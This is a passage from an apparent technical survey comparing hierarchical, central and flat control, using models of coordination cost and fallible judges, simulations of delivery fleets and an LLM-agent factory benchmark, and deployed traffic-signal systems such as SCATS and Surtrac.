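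*Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (Malone, 1987) compares two hierarchies and two markets by their production, coordination and vulnerability costs. In a product hierarchy, each division has its own workers, who serve only that division. In a functional hierarchy, an executive office passes tasks to functional managers, who assign them to the best available workers in a shared pool. In a centralised market, customers bring their tasks to a broker, who finds the best worker. In a decentralised market, customers ask all the suitable workers for bids, much as in the contract net.

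The product hierarchy comes closest to hierarchical control with standing roles. The functional hierarchy is nearer to central control, since its managers place every task. The rankings below come from Malone's earlier working paper on the model:

| Structure | Production cost | Coordination cost | Vulnerability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | Highest | Lowest | Higher than the decentralised market; otherwise undetermined |
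| Functional hierarchy | Low | Second lowest | Higher than both markets |
| Centralised market | Low | Second highest | Higher than the decentralised market |
| Decentralised market | Low | Highest | Lowest |

Production costs are highest in the product hierarchy because one division's workers may sit idle while another division's tasks queue. Coordination costs depend on the number of links and messages. With m suitable workers, the decentralised market uses 2m + 2 messages per task: m requests, m bids, an award and a report of completion. Six ambulances would need 14 messages, compared with 4 through a broker, and the gap widens as the fleet grows. Real overhead may not follow message counts this closely. Kim and colleagues measured slightly more overhead in orchestrated teams of language-model agents than in flat teams that debated.

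Malone's model of vulnerability assumes that workers and managers fail independently, and that reassigning a task costs less than stopping one product, which costs less than stopping them all. The decentralised market is least vulnerable because a worker's failure only delays a task until someone else takes it, while a failed broker or functional manager stops every product. Malone pointed out that a division with only one worker of each kind stops when any one of them fails, whereas a shared pool can reassign the work. Some organisation theorists had argued that separate divisions contain failures. Whether a divisional or a functional hierarchy is more vulnerable therefore depends on how often managers fail compared with workers, and on the cost of each kind of failure. A reply in the same journal, *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, widens the definition of vulnerability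 to include the opportunities lost when a structure cannot adjust to changed conditions.

### Which errors get through

In Malone's model, workers fail by stopping, but agents can also keep working and be wrong. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging two fallible judges who accept or reject proposals. In their "hierarchy", a proposal goes ahead only if both judges accept it. In their "polyarchy", it goes ahead if either judge does. If each judge independently accepts a proposal with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones.

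Suppose ambulance crews ask for a helicopter, and each judge approves 80 percent of necessary requests and 20 percent of unnecessary ones. The last row of the table adds a committee, a form that Sah and Stiglitz analysed later in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

| Rule | Necessary requests approved | Unnecessary requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges must approve | 64% | 4% |
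| Either judge may approve | 96% | 36% |
| Two of three judges must approve | 90% | 10% |

If both kinds of request are equally common, and an unnecessary flight loses as much as a necessary one gains, the two-judge rules do equally well. The polyarchy does better when necessary flights are more common or more valuable, and the hierarchy does better when unnecessary ones lose more. The committee beats both in the equal case, but it takes three judgements per request if everyone votes, while the other rules average one and a half. More judges would reduce errors further. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that the theorem about getting complete reliability from unreliable components requires infinitely many of them, and thus infinite cost.

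No one assigns roles in these models. When a planner must approve its workers' proposals, each proposal is judged twice, first by the worker and then by the planner, which suits actions that are hard to undo. Agents that are each allowed to act alone are closer to a polyarchy.

### When a manager stops working

In a hypothetical hierarchy of 100 workers, each group of ten has a middle manager, and one top manager oversees the middle managers. Every manager works 99 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. A worker's chain of command is intact when both managers above it are working, which is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent of the time.

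On average, then, only about two workers in 100 lack direction. But the top manager is down 1 percent of the time, or more than three and a half days a year, and during that time all 100 lack direction at once. If the workers instead lost contact independently, each for 2 percent of the time, the average would be the same, but they would almost never all lose contact together.

The harm from losing the top manager depends on what workers do without direction. If they stop, the system averages 98 percent of its normal output and produces nothing while the top manager is down. If they keep their last roles and still achieve 80 percent of normal output, the average rises to 99.6 percent and the worst case to 80 percent. Standing roles make this easy, because a crew assigned to the north bank can keep covering it. A centrally controlled vehicle that has finished its last task has nothing to do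 unless its designer gave it a fallback rule. Old roles become less suitable as conditions change, so output would fall below 80 percent during a long failure.

Another rule lets middle managers run their groups alone when the top manager is silent. If the top manager fails, the system then loses only the coordination between groups, which is a small loss in a nearly decomposable system. A designer could also add a deputy. If the top manager and the deputy are each down 1 percent of the time, independently, both are down for only 1 hour in 10,000. If one failure in ten disables both, perhaps because they run on the same server, both are down for about 11 hours in 10,000.

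On average output alone, a flat team would have to reach 98 percent of the hierarchy's normal output to beat even a hierarchy with no fallback. The stronger objection to such a hierarchy is that it can, on rare occasions, fail completely, which matters more to an ambulance service than to a parcel firm. Fallback rules work only if agents notice that their manager has failed. The planner in *DynaHMRC* that left every robot idle was still running, so a rule triggered by the planner's silence would not have helped.

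### When workers make mistakes

Suppose that ten workers each do one part of a job, each makes an error 5 percent of the time, and any error spoils the result. If nobody checks the parts, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. A planner that catches and corrects three quarters of the errors reduces each worker's effective error rate to 1.25 percent, and the job fails 12 percent of the time.

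The planner's own plan may also be wrong. If a wrong plan always spoils the job and happens with probability q, the job succeeds with probability (1 − q) × 0.9875¹⁰. This falls below the unchecked team's 0.95¹⁰ when q exceeds about 32 percent. The threshold depends on how well the planner checks:

| Share of errors caught | Failure rate with a correct plan | Planner does worse if its plan is wrong more often than |
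|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 25% | 32% | 12% |
| 50% | 22% | 23% |
| 75% | 12% | 32% |
| 90% | 5% | 37% |

The planner's advantage here comes entirely from checking, which flat teams can also do. If the workers check each other's parts and catch half the errors, they fail in 22 percent of runs. The planner, which catches three quarters of the errors, then fails less often than they do only if its plan is wrong in less than about 12 percent of runs. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects good work.

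The 40 percent figure comes from needing ten correct parts, so one agent doing all ten with the same error rate for each part would fail just as often. Whether real teams amplify errors beyond this has to be measured. Kim and colleagues did so in language-model teams, and other researchers have studied it by injecting faults.

Correlated errors change these results in different ways. If all ten workers always err together, for instance because they rely on the same misleading document, the unchecked team fails only 5 percent of the time, because the errors fall in fewer runs. A planner that catches the shared error three times in four reduces this to 1.25 percent. Adding a planner can therefore help much less than before, and it lowers the overall failure rate only if the plan is wrong in less than about 4 percent of runs.

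Correlation between the workers and the checker is more harmful. Suppose the workers err independently of each other, but half of their errors come from a blind spot that the planner shares, and the planner catches three quarters of the rest. The job then fails 27 percent of the time instead of 12 percent, and the threshold for a wrong plan falls from 32 percent to 18 percent. Extra judges are also less useful when they judge alike. If Sah and Stiglitz's two judges always agreed, their hierarchy and polyarchy would make identical decisions. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) proves limits on how much a second approval can reduce errors in networks of software agents, taking such correlation into account.

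### Experiments on human groups

In the late 1940s, psychologists began testing how the shape of a network affects a group. For *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the thesis behind a 1951 paper, Leavitt (1949) seated students in groups of five around a table with partitions between them. Each student had a card with five symbols, and the group had to pass written notes through slots to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. By closing some of the slots, Leavitt created four networks: a circle, a chain, a Y, and a wheel in which everyone wrote to one central person. Five groups worked in each network, and each group solved 15 problems.

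Any five-person network can solve the problem with eight messages, four to gather the information in one place and four to send out the answer. Finishing faster takes more messages. Leavitt describes one pattern that needs five rounds and eight messages, and another that needs three rounds and eleven. This trade-off resembles Radner's between processors and delay.

The wheel groups used few messages, were well organised and had a definite leader. The circle groups were erratic, sent many messages and had no leader, but their members enjoyed the work more. People at the centre of a network were generally the most satisfied, and those at the edge the least. The experiment varied who could write to whom, and leadership followed from a person's position in the network. So it supports gathering information in one place for a simple task, but does not test a planner with authority to assign roles.

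The task suits a centre unusually well because there is only one fact per person to collect. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a follow-up from the 1950s, describes the design as stripped of the complexities of large-scale social groups. There is weak evidence that complex work favours less centralised networks. Crino, White and Porfert, in *Simulation*, had groups make management decisions in a computer simulation while communicating by telephone, and groups in a chain outperformed those in a wheel. The evidence is weak because this was a pilot study and did not include a circle.

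### Adding links across a hierarchy

Dodds and colleagues studied how to relieve an overloaded centre without removing it. They started with a pure tree and added links that carry information but no authority. Their study therefore compares hierarchies with and without lateral communication, and does not include a flat design.

The 111-node tree from the reading example shows why such links might help. If every node sends one message to another node chosen at random, and messages can travel only along the tree, the top node handles an average of 101 of the 111 messages. If nodes send messages only to others with the same immediate superior, the top node handles only the ten that its direct subordinates send each other. A tree therefore works well for a nearly decomposable task and badly for one that needs constant contact between distant groups. When a node near the top fails, it also cuts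 off every node below it.

Dodds and colleagues chose the new links at random, giving each pair of nodes a probability proportional to

e^(−D/λ) × e^(−x/ζ).

Here D is the depth in the tree of the pair's closest shared superior, and x measures how far the two nodes are below that superior. λ controls how quickly links become rarer as D increases, and ζ does the same for x. When both are near zero, new links connect only the top node's direct subordinates. When both are very large, links can appear anywhere with equal probability. A large λ and a ζ near zero produce links between members of the same team. Intermediate values produce what Dodds and colleagues call multiscale networks, which have extra links at every level, with most near the top.

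One test measured whether any node received more messages than it could process, and the other measured whether the network stayed connected when nodes failed. Multiscale networks did well on both across a wide range of conditions, and gained most of their robustness from a small number of added links. Neither test measured the quality of decisions, but the results suggest that an organisation like the Incident Command System, which keeps a strict chain of command and lets information move sideways, can avoid much of a pure tree's fragility without connecting everyone to everyone else.

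## Simulations of trucking and factory scheduling

The models above count a planner's reading time in abstract steps, but a truck keeps driving while its planner computes, so a very good plan may arrive too late to be useful. *Multi-agent systems for dynamic logistics* (Van Lon, 2017) reports a simulation study, conducted with Tom Holvoet, that measures this trade-off in a delivery fleet. The study compares central control with flat control, in which vehicles bid for orders, and does not include a hierarchy.

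The vehicles collect and deliver parcels, and every pickup and delivery has a time window. Nobody knows about an order until a customer announces it. Vehicles have unlimited capacity and may change destination at any moment. The global objective is to minimise total driving time plus all lateness, including late returns to the depot at the end of the day.

### Dynamism, urgency and scale

Supporters of flat control often claim that it suits large, fast-changing problems. Earlier experiments could not test this well because they varied several properties at once. Van Lon defines three properties that an experimenter can set separately.

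Urgency is the time from an order's announcement to the end of its pickup window, so a lower number means a more urgent order. The study used 5, 20 and 35 minutes. Scale is the factor by which both the number of vehicles and the number of orders were multiplied, and it was 1, 5 or 10. At scale 1, customers placed 120 orders in four hours. At scale 10, they placed 1,200, and the fleet had 100 vehicles.

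Dynamism measures how evenly new orders arrive over the day. If n orders arrive in a period of length T, the perfectly even gap between them is θ = T/n. A gap δᵢ that is shorter than θ receives a penalty of

σᵢ = (θ − δᵢ) + ((θ − δᵢ)/θ) σᵢ₋₁,

and a longer gap receives none. The second term makes several short gaps in a row count for more than the same gaps scattered through the day. The degree of dynamism is 1 − Σσᵢ/Σσ̄ᵢ, where σ̄ᵢ has θ as its first term whatever the gap. With four orders in an hour, θ is 15 minutes. Orders 15 minutes apart score 100 percent, four orders at once score 0, and two pairs half an hour apart score 33 percent. A highly dynamic day in this sense has a steady flow of orders, while a day with low dynamism has bursts and quiet spells. The study used 20, 50 and 80 percent.

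These values give 27 combinations. For each one, the researchers generated ten sets of orders and ran each set three times, so each method went through 810 simulations.

### A central optimiser against a bidding fleet

Both methods used the same search algorithm, from the open-source planning program OptaPlanner, and the same amount of processor time. The central method searches over the routes of all vehicles together. When a new order arrives, it adds the order to its best plan so far and continues searching.

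In the bidding fleet, each new order starts a contract-net auction. Every vehicle runs the solver on its own route to estimate how much the order would add to its costs, and the solver stops after 15 milliseconds without improvement. A vehicle can later re-auction an order it has not begun to collect. The simulated vehicles keep moving while either method computes.

Over all 27 settings, the central method cost 94.2 percent as much as the bidding fleet on average. It was significantly cheaper in 18 settings and the fleet was significantly cheaper in 4. The other 5 were undecided. The table gives the central method's cost as a percentage of the fleet's at 50 percent dynamism:

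| Time to react | Scale 1 | Scale 5 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97.8 (not significant) | 108.9 | 115.3 |
| 20 minutes | 89.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| 35 minutes | 84.0 | 87.0 | 88.8 |

The fleet beat the central method in four settings, all with 5 minutes to react, a scale of 5 or 10, and dynamism of 50 or 80 percent. In those settings, the central method cost 112.3 percent as much as the fleet on average. With 20 minutes to react, the central method cost less in all nine settings, though one difference was not significant.

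Van Lon suggests that the central method needs more time than very urgent orders allow to make use of its view of the whole fleet. An auction divides the search into small parts, because each vehicle considers only its own route. At scale 10, a new order arrives every 12 seconds on average, and the central method has to fit it into a joint plan for 100 vehicles. The fleet can compute bids for the same order with 100 short searches, which take about 1.5 seconds in total if each runs for little more than 15 milliseconds. When orders allow 35 minutes, the central method can start with a rough plan and improve it before anyone is late. This explanation fits the table, but the study did not include a direct test of it, such as giving the central method a faster processor.

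The fleet's advantage disappeared when orders came in bursts. At 20 percent dynamism, with 5 minutes to react and a scale of 10, the two methods cost almost exactly the same. This is probably because the central method can assign a whole burst together, while the contract net awards orders one at a time, as in the earlier example with two responders.

Dynamism, urgency or scale alone did not favour the bidding fleet, so van Lon rejected the general claims that bidding copes better with any of them. Some effects were also the opposite of what the researchers expected. Both methods usually cost less per order at larger scales, because a bigger fleet is more likely to have a vehicle nearby. Orders that arrived steadily generally cost less to serve than orders that arrived in bursts.

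Bidding vehicles also face a trade-off between speed and quality. In tuning tests with large fleets, costs were 28 percent higher when vehicles stopped calculating a bid after 1 millisecond without improvement than when they stopped after 10, presumably because the bids were poor estimates. A limit of 25 milliseconds raised costs by 10 percent compared with the 10-millisecond limit, because the vehicles shared a processor and had to wait for one another's calculations. Letting vehicles auction orders again lowered costs by only about 3 percent at the best setting, where about a third of the repeat auctions moved an order to another vehicle.

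This tuning may have helped the fleet in the settings that it won. The researchers tuned the fleet on large-scale problems from the same generator as the final test, but chose the central method's algorithm using an older and smaller set of problems. On that older set, the best OptaPlanner configurations produced solutions that cost 5 to 26 percent more than those from specialised algorithms by Gendreau and colleagues, so a stronger central optimiser might have closed the gap. Sharing a processor kept the comparison fair but worked against the fleet, because in a real fleet each vehicle could compute its bids on its own computer.

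If dividing the search helped, the result is more about how to compute a plan than about who has the authority to make it. Van Lon points out that a central method could divide the problem similarly. A hierarchy could too, by giving each group of vehicles its own district and dispatcher, but the study did not try this.

### Better bidding rules

Van Lon, Branke and Holvoet (2017), in *Optimizing agents with genetic programming*, kept the auctions but calculated bids with a formula instead of a solver. They found the formulas by genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, tests them in simulation, and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each search ran for 100 generations with a population of 500 formulas. The formulas could use quantities such as the extra driving time an order would cause, the resulting lateness, and the slack in a vehicle's schedule. The searches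 took 103 million simulations in total, which about 80 computers completed in ten days.

Some searches trained formulas on one kind of problem and others on a mixture, but all used only small-scale problems. The formulas trained on the mixture still led to significantly lower costs than the solver's bids in all 27 settings, including those with ten times as many vehicles and orders.

The same formulas had a lower average cost than the central optimiser in 13 settings and a higher one in 14. Eight of the wins and four of the losses were significant. Van Lon and colleagues conclude that evolved bidding beats the central optimiser in most situations, but they count whichever of four groups of formulas did best in each setting. Even by that count, the central optimiser came first in 11 of the 27 settings. As before, bidding did relatively better on urgent and large problems.

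One setting illustrates how much the bidding algorithm matters. With 50 percent dynamism, 20 minutes to react and a scale of 10, the two studies give these average costs per order:

| Method | Cost per order |
|---|---|
| Central optimiser | 9.3 |
| Bidding with the solver, earlier tuning | 10.6 |
| Bidding with the solver, later tuning | 9.7 |
| Bidding with formulas trained on the mixture | 8.8 |

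Nobody has authority over the vehicles in any of the three bidding fleets, yet the fleets' costs range from below the central optimiser's to above it. A comparison of one central algorithm with one bidding algorithm is therefore weak evidence about how hierarchical and flat control compare in general.

Speed was only part of the formulas' advantage over the solver. Van Lon and colleagues artificially delayed the bids from one formula and ran it on ten sets of orders from the setting in the table. Its cost per order was 8.6 with no delay and 9.3 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, compared with 10.6 for the solver. The 100-millisecond delay made the formula slower than the solver, so its lower cost must have come from better estimates. It did worse than the solver only at 200 milliseconds, when its cost per order was 11.1.

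Those better estimates probably came from training. The formulas were trained on thousands of simulated days and could allow for the orders that usually come next, while the solver considered only orders already placed. A central optimiser could also learn to anticipate orders, but the researchers did not train one, so the study compares trained bidding with untrained central planning.

### Container trucks

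Fischer and colleagues (1995) compared central planning with bidding vehicles before van Lon and Holvoet did. According to van Lon, Fischer's group found that the two did about equally well overall and that bidding did relatively better when tasks were urgent.

*Agent Performance in Vehicle Routing when the Only Thing Certain is Uncertainty* (Mahr, Srour and colleagues, 2008) varied how many jobs a company knows about in advance. The simulations used data from a Dutch firm that moves sea containers by road, and covered 26 days with 34 trucks and 65 jobs a day. The central method re-solved the routing problem every 30 seconds. In the flat design, trucks bid for jobs, could drop a job for a better one, and occasionally released a job at random so that others could bid for it. The study scored each method by the hours its trucks drove empty, plus a penalty for each rejected job equal to the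 hours it would have taken.

| Jobs known at 6 a.m. | Central method, hours per day | Bidding trucks, hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| Half | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| One in ten | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| None | 36.2 | 35.9 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The bidding trucks' costs hardly changed, because the trucks bid on jobs one at a time and gained little from knowing them all at the start. The central method benefited greatly from knowing jobs in advance, so it lost its advantage as fewer were known. Mahr and colleagues call the two methods equally competitive when at least half the jobs are unknown, though 26 days are too few to rule out a difference of about two hours either way.

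The bidding trucks also rejected more jobs than the central method in the first three cases. When all jobs were known, they rejected 1.65 a day and the central method rejected none. A truck that rejects a job has no information about whether every other truck will reject it too, so it is hard for a flat team to control a total such as the number of rejections.

These results do not fully agree with van Lon's findings. Jobs not known at the start of the day arrived about two hours before a truck had to leave the pickup point. That is ample time by the standards of van Lon's study, yet central planning had no clear advantage. The studies used different algorithms for both kinds of control and different measures of cost, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A later study by some of the same researchers, which van Lon summarises, also had mixed results. Bidding did better when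 the time needed to serve each job was highly uncertain, but central optimisation did better when service times were extremely uncertain and job arrivals were uncertain too.

Mes and colleagues (2007) reported a clearer win for agents, which always beat two look-ahead scheduling rules on a simulated underground transport network. The rules were simple, and van Lon notes that the researchers did not define them exactly. The agent system was not entirely flat either, because according to Mahr and colleagues it had higher-level agents that gathered information for the ones below.

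In *Talking Trucks*, Pingen, van Ommeren and colleagues made the comparison using real orders from a logistics firm. They ran three trials, each planning one day of 37 to 41 orders for 8 or 9 trucks. Each truck had a software agent that drew up possible schedules for the truck's day, exchanged costs with the agents competing for the same orders, and chose the schedule with the lowest combined cost for itself and those agents.

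The agents placed every order with none late, and in the second trial they used one truck fewer than any other method. The firm's existing central solver placed 95, 97 and 83 percent of the orders, but it worked under stricter rules that made every truck return to base after each delivery and treated delivery windows as fixed deadlines. That put it at a particular disadvantage in the third trial, where 12 of the 41 orders had windows as long as a whole day.

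The comparison with the firm's human planners is uneven too. The agents' method did not allow them to plan a late delivery, and the researchers estimated driving times from distances. The human planners' record came from actual operations, yet they were almost as punctual. Pingen and colleagues also adjusted the agents after each trial and ran the final version on the same three days. The planners who reviewed the agents' schedules judged them realistic, so negotiating agents can produce workable plans. The trials do not show that doing without a central planner made the plans better.

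### A factory with four forms of control

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, come closer to testing a hierarchy proper. Their benchmark, DESBench, simulates a factory in which language-model agents decide where each job goes. The main version has one plant, five areas and twelve cells, which are groups of machines. Ten jobs pass through four stages of work while machines break down, buffers fill up, and energy use and carbon emissions count against fixed limits. The researchers compared four designs:

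- Under central control, the plant agent sends each job directly to a cell, and the cell has to accept it.
- Under hierarchical control, the plant agent chooses an area, the area's agent chooses a cell, and the cell has to accept. Problems go back up to the plant.
- Under "heterarchical" control, cells bid for jobs and may refuse them. A mediator still runs the bidding and the three levels remain, so this is not a team of equals.
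- Under holonic control, cells may refuse jobs, and an area can try its other cells before it turns to the plant.

The researchers tested three language models in each of two software frameworks, with 30 runs for each pairing. The averages for GPT-5.4 in the LangGraph framework were:

| Design | Time at end of run | Total lateness of finished jobs | Jobs finished | Messages | Limit violations | Runs cut short |
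|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 78.2 | 255.6 | 9.8 | 118 | 32.4 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 66.5 | 156.9 | 9.2 | 115 | 57.2 | 13% |
| Bidding with a mediator | 64.4 | 154.0 | 10.0 | 471 | 57.7 | 0% |
| Holonic | 25.9 | 30.7 | 2.8 | 90 | 5.3 | 93% |

The holonic design finished fewer than three jobs in ten, although it appears to be by far the fastest and most punctual. The first column records when a run stopped, even if it stopped because the factory was deadlocked or making no progress, and lateness counts only finished jobs. The holonic design finished about 0.11 jobs per unit of time, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 0.14 for the hierarchy and 0.16 for the bidding design.

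Wang and colleagues warn about the completion times, but they also say the holonic design stayed within limits best because its local decisions were cautious. Most of its good record with GPT-5.4 probably came from doing so little work. With Gemini 3 Flash, it finished 9.0 jobs and had 51 violations, close to the hierarchy's 55.

In all six pairings of model and framework, runs under the hierarchy ended earlier than those under central control, and bidding used the most messages, between 243 and 471 per run. The hierarchy and the bidding design also broke limits more often than central control. As with the holonic design, the hierarchy's runs were shorter partly because it left jobs unfinished, especially with Qwen 3.5, where it finished fewer than eight. The comparison is fairer with Gemini, which finished nearly all jobs. Its runs lasted 62 units of time under the hierarchy and 75 under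 central control.

Wang and colleagues describe the hierarchy as robust, but their figures support this only in comparison with the holonic design. On average across the six pairings, 3 percent of runs were cut short under central control, 9 percent under bidding, 20 percent under the hierarchy and 68 percent under holonic control. In every pairing, the hierarchy had more runs cut short than either central control or bidding. With Qwen 3.5, it failed to complete about a third of its runs.

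The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from a smaller factory with three areas and nine cells. All runs there under central, hierarchical and bidding control finished all ten jobs, so their completion times are directly comparable. The hierarchy finished 21 to 27 percent sooner than central control, with less lateness and fewer violations. But the bidding design was about as fast, so the gain did not depend on requiring cells to follow orders. The extra decisions in both designs may have helped. Each adds a decision at the area level, and the hierarchy required about 150 decisions per run, compared with 90 under central control.

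Results from the two factories also cast doubt on the researchers' statement that central control scales poorly. With GPT-5.4 in LangGraph, runs in the larger factory lasted 43 percent longer than in the smaller one under central control, and 61 percent longer under the hierarchy. Each job in the larger factory also had an extra stage, so runs would have taken longer under any design.

In the smaller factory, the holonic design with Gemini in LangGraph matched the hierarchy on all 15 main measures, which suggests that the cells never used their right to refuse. But with GPT-5.4, it finished only 6.8 jobs and every run was cut short. The design's failures therefore seem to depend on how a model uses its freedom to refuse. The prompt may have made poor refusals more likely, since it told each agent to reply with the number of an action and not to reason. Agents might do better if they could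 think through a refusal or explain it to the area's agent.

Unlike van Lon's central optimiser, which searches for a joint plan, DESBench's central controller is a language model that picks a cell for one job at a time, using a limited summary of the factory. Its results are therefore weak evidence of the best that central control could achieve. The designs differ in what information agents receive as well as in who has authority. The simulated factory also pauses while agents decide, so the time pressure that favoured van Lon's bidding fleet could not arise.

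## Traffic signals in simulation and on the street

Each agent controls the signals at one junction, and the global objective is usually to minimize the total travel time or delay of all vehicles. Vehicles keep arriving at a junction while its agent chooses the next signal, and a queue at one junction can block the next. Cities have run both hierarchical and flat signal systems, so some of the evidence comes from outside simulation.

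*Data-driven generalized perimeter control* (Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a controller can set. The phases are combinations of lights that let compatible streams of traffic cross together. The split is the share of time each phase gets. The cycle time is how long the signal takes to run through all its phases. Longer cycles lose a smaller share of time to changeovers, but they keep drivers at quiet junctions waiting longer. The offset is the delay between the start of the cycle at one junction and at the next.

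Offsets matter because a green light releases vehicles in a platoon. If the next junction is 300 metres away and the platoon travels at 15 metres per second, that junction should turn green about 20 seconds later. If it turns red instead, the whole platoon stops. Junctions also interact through spillback, in which a queue fills the road and blocks the junction behind it, so drivers there cannot move even on green.

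### Who decides in deployed systems

SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) is close to central control. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems collect detector data from across a network, adjust the coordinated timings and send new settings to each junction. It notes that the communication and computing required grow with the network, and that a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

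SCATS, which began in Sydney, divides authority between two levels. A regional computer sets target splits, cycle times and offsets. According to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*, this computer uses detector reports that arrive at the end of every green period. The encyclopaedia article *Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System* explains that the roadside controller can then extend a green, end it early or skip a phase that no one needs. This is hierarchical control, although researchers often classify SCATS, along with SCOOT, as centralised. AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, which gives Australian practitioners' view, stresses that no single computer runs everything and that engineers should link junctions only where necessary. That advice suits a city whose districts are nearly decomposable.

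SCATS also has a fallback that protects its hierarchy if the planner fails. NPTEL's course notes *Traffic Signal Design* describe modes in which junctions run time plans after a computer or communication failure, or respond to their own detectors in isolation. In Road Traffic Technology's *The SCATS® Specialists*, the vendor states that signals keep operating, with changed behaviour, if they lose contact with the regional computer. Neither source measures how much delay grows during an outage.

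Surtrac, a traffic signal system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is flat. Each junction groups approaching vehicles into queues and platoons, treats each group as a job, and looks for the order of jobs that causes the least total delay (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). In its first deployment, Surtrac predicted traffic up to 120 seconds ahead and could revise its schedule every second. Each junction also sends its downstream neighbours a forecast of the traffic they will receive from it. They use this forecast in their own schedules and send forecasts in turn, so information can travel across several junctions without a controller directing them.

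This exchange can go wrong when neighbours keep changing their schedules in response to each other, or when a short road fills up. Surtrac has extra rules for both problems, such as changing phase early to prevent spillback. If messages from a neighbour stop for less than about 20 seconds, a junction can keep using recent data. During a longer failure, it estimates arrivals from the flow at its own stop line. Smith and colleagues expected short failures to have little effect on the whole system, but they did not test this in their street trial.

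### The Pittsburgh trial

The trial took place in 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district, spaced an average of 382 feet apart. Eight of them had used coordinated timing plans during rush hours and responded to local detectors at other times. Engineers had optimised those plans with standard software and installed them in early 2011. The ninth junction had used a single fixed plan, uncoordinated with the others.

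Smith and colleagues drove 12 busy routes through the district, under the old control in March and under Surtrac in June. Under each system, they made three runs in each of four periods of the day, plus one extra on a Friday afternoon. Weighted by traffic volume, travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and the number of stops by 31 percent. Emissions, which they estimated from fuel use, fell by 21 percent. The reduction in travel time ranged from 18 percent in the evening to 33 percent at midday. Some drivers were worse off, because in three of the four periods only eight of the 12 routes improved.

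Traffic volumes were about 5 percent higher in June, which should have made Surtrac's task slightly harder. But the sample was small, the two sets of runs were three months apart, and the developers evaluated their own system. The trial therefore supports adaptive flat control over the older mixture of preset plans and uncoordinated signals used as the baseline, but it did not compare Surtrac with SCATS or any other working hierarchy.

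*Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports that Surtrac brought improvements at nine more junctions similar to those in the first trial. This makes a fluke less likely, but Surtrac's developers ran both evaluations. The US Department of Transportation (2013) summarized the developers' study of the pilot.

### A local rule with a guarantee

Max-pressure is a simpler flat rule that needs no forecasts or schedules. Each junction compares the queues waiting to enter a road with the queues already on that road. For vehicles going from road l to road m, the weight is

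w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σₚ r(m,p) x(m,p).

Here x(l,m) is the number of vehicles waiting to make that movement, and r(m,p) is the share of vehicles on road m that will continue to road p. The junction multiplies each weight by the rate at which vehicles can cross on green, adds up the results for all the movements in each phase, and gives the green to the phase with the highest total.

Suppose two phases each serve one queue, every road has one queue, and vehicles cross at the same rate everywhere. A queue of 12 feeding a road that already holds 11 has a pressure of 1. A queue of 8 feeding a road that holds 2 has a pressure of 6, so the shorter queue gets the green. A rule that always served the longest queue would send more vehicles into the already crowded road.

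In 2013, Varaiya proved that, under certain assumptions, the local max-pressure rule can handle as much traffic as any controller. Demand is feasible if some mix of signal settings would give every movement more capacity, on average, than its traffic needs. Max-pressure keeps the long-run average number of waiting vehicles bounded for any feasible demand, and no controller can do so above that limit. A central planner with a perfect forecast therefore could not increase the volume of traffic that the network can sustain, except perhaps when demand exactly equals capacity.

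The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. In the example, moving one vehicle from the queue of 12 to the queue of 11 leaves the sum for those two queues at 265, while moving one from the queue of 8 to the queue of 2 reduces their sum from 68 to 58. Max-pressure in effect favours the phase that reduces the total most. When demand is feasible and queues are long, the total falls on average, which stops the queues from growing forever. The theorem does not guarantee short queues, so a planner could still reduce delay.

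The assumptions are strong. Roads have unlimited space, vehicles join the next queue as soon as they leave the last one, and every turning movement has its own queue. The proportions of vehicles that turn each way stay fixed whatever the signals do. The original model also ignores the time lost when a signal changes phase. The assumption of unlimited space matters most to the case for a planner, because it rules out spillback. Al Asif and colleagues report that Li and Jabari later extended the guarantee to networks whose internal roads have limited space. Roads leading into the network still had unlimited space, so excess traffic could always wait outside.

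Max-pressure also does nothing explicit to create green waves, but creating them doesn't necessarily require a planner. One version in the review, by Ahmed and colleagues (2025), gives more weight to fast-moving vehicles so that platoons can pass without stopping. In its designers' simulation, it produced less delay than SCATS and several other forms of max-pressure. The review quantifies only one street result for a whole network rule, and it is more modest. A version based on travel times reduced them by 4 percent compared with optimised fixed timings. The much larger gain in Pittsburgh may partly reflect a weaker baseline.

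### Holding traffic outside a district

The case for an upper level is strongest when a district is close to gridlock. As more vehicles enter the district, total traffic flow rises to a maximum, then falls as queues begin to block one another. A signal controller that measures only the queues near its own junction cannot detect when the whole district has passed this point. Perimeter control, also called gating, measures the number of vehicles in the district and, when there are too many, shortens the green lights for inbound traffic at the boundary.

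A common version updates the inbound green time u at each step by

u(t) = u(t−1) − K₁[n(t) − n(t−1)] − K₂[n(t) − n*],

where n is the number of vehicles inside, n* is the target, and K₁ and K₂ set the strength of the response. The controller thus reduces inflow when the district is filling up, and again when it is above the target.

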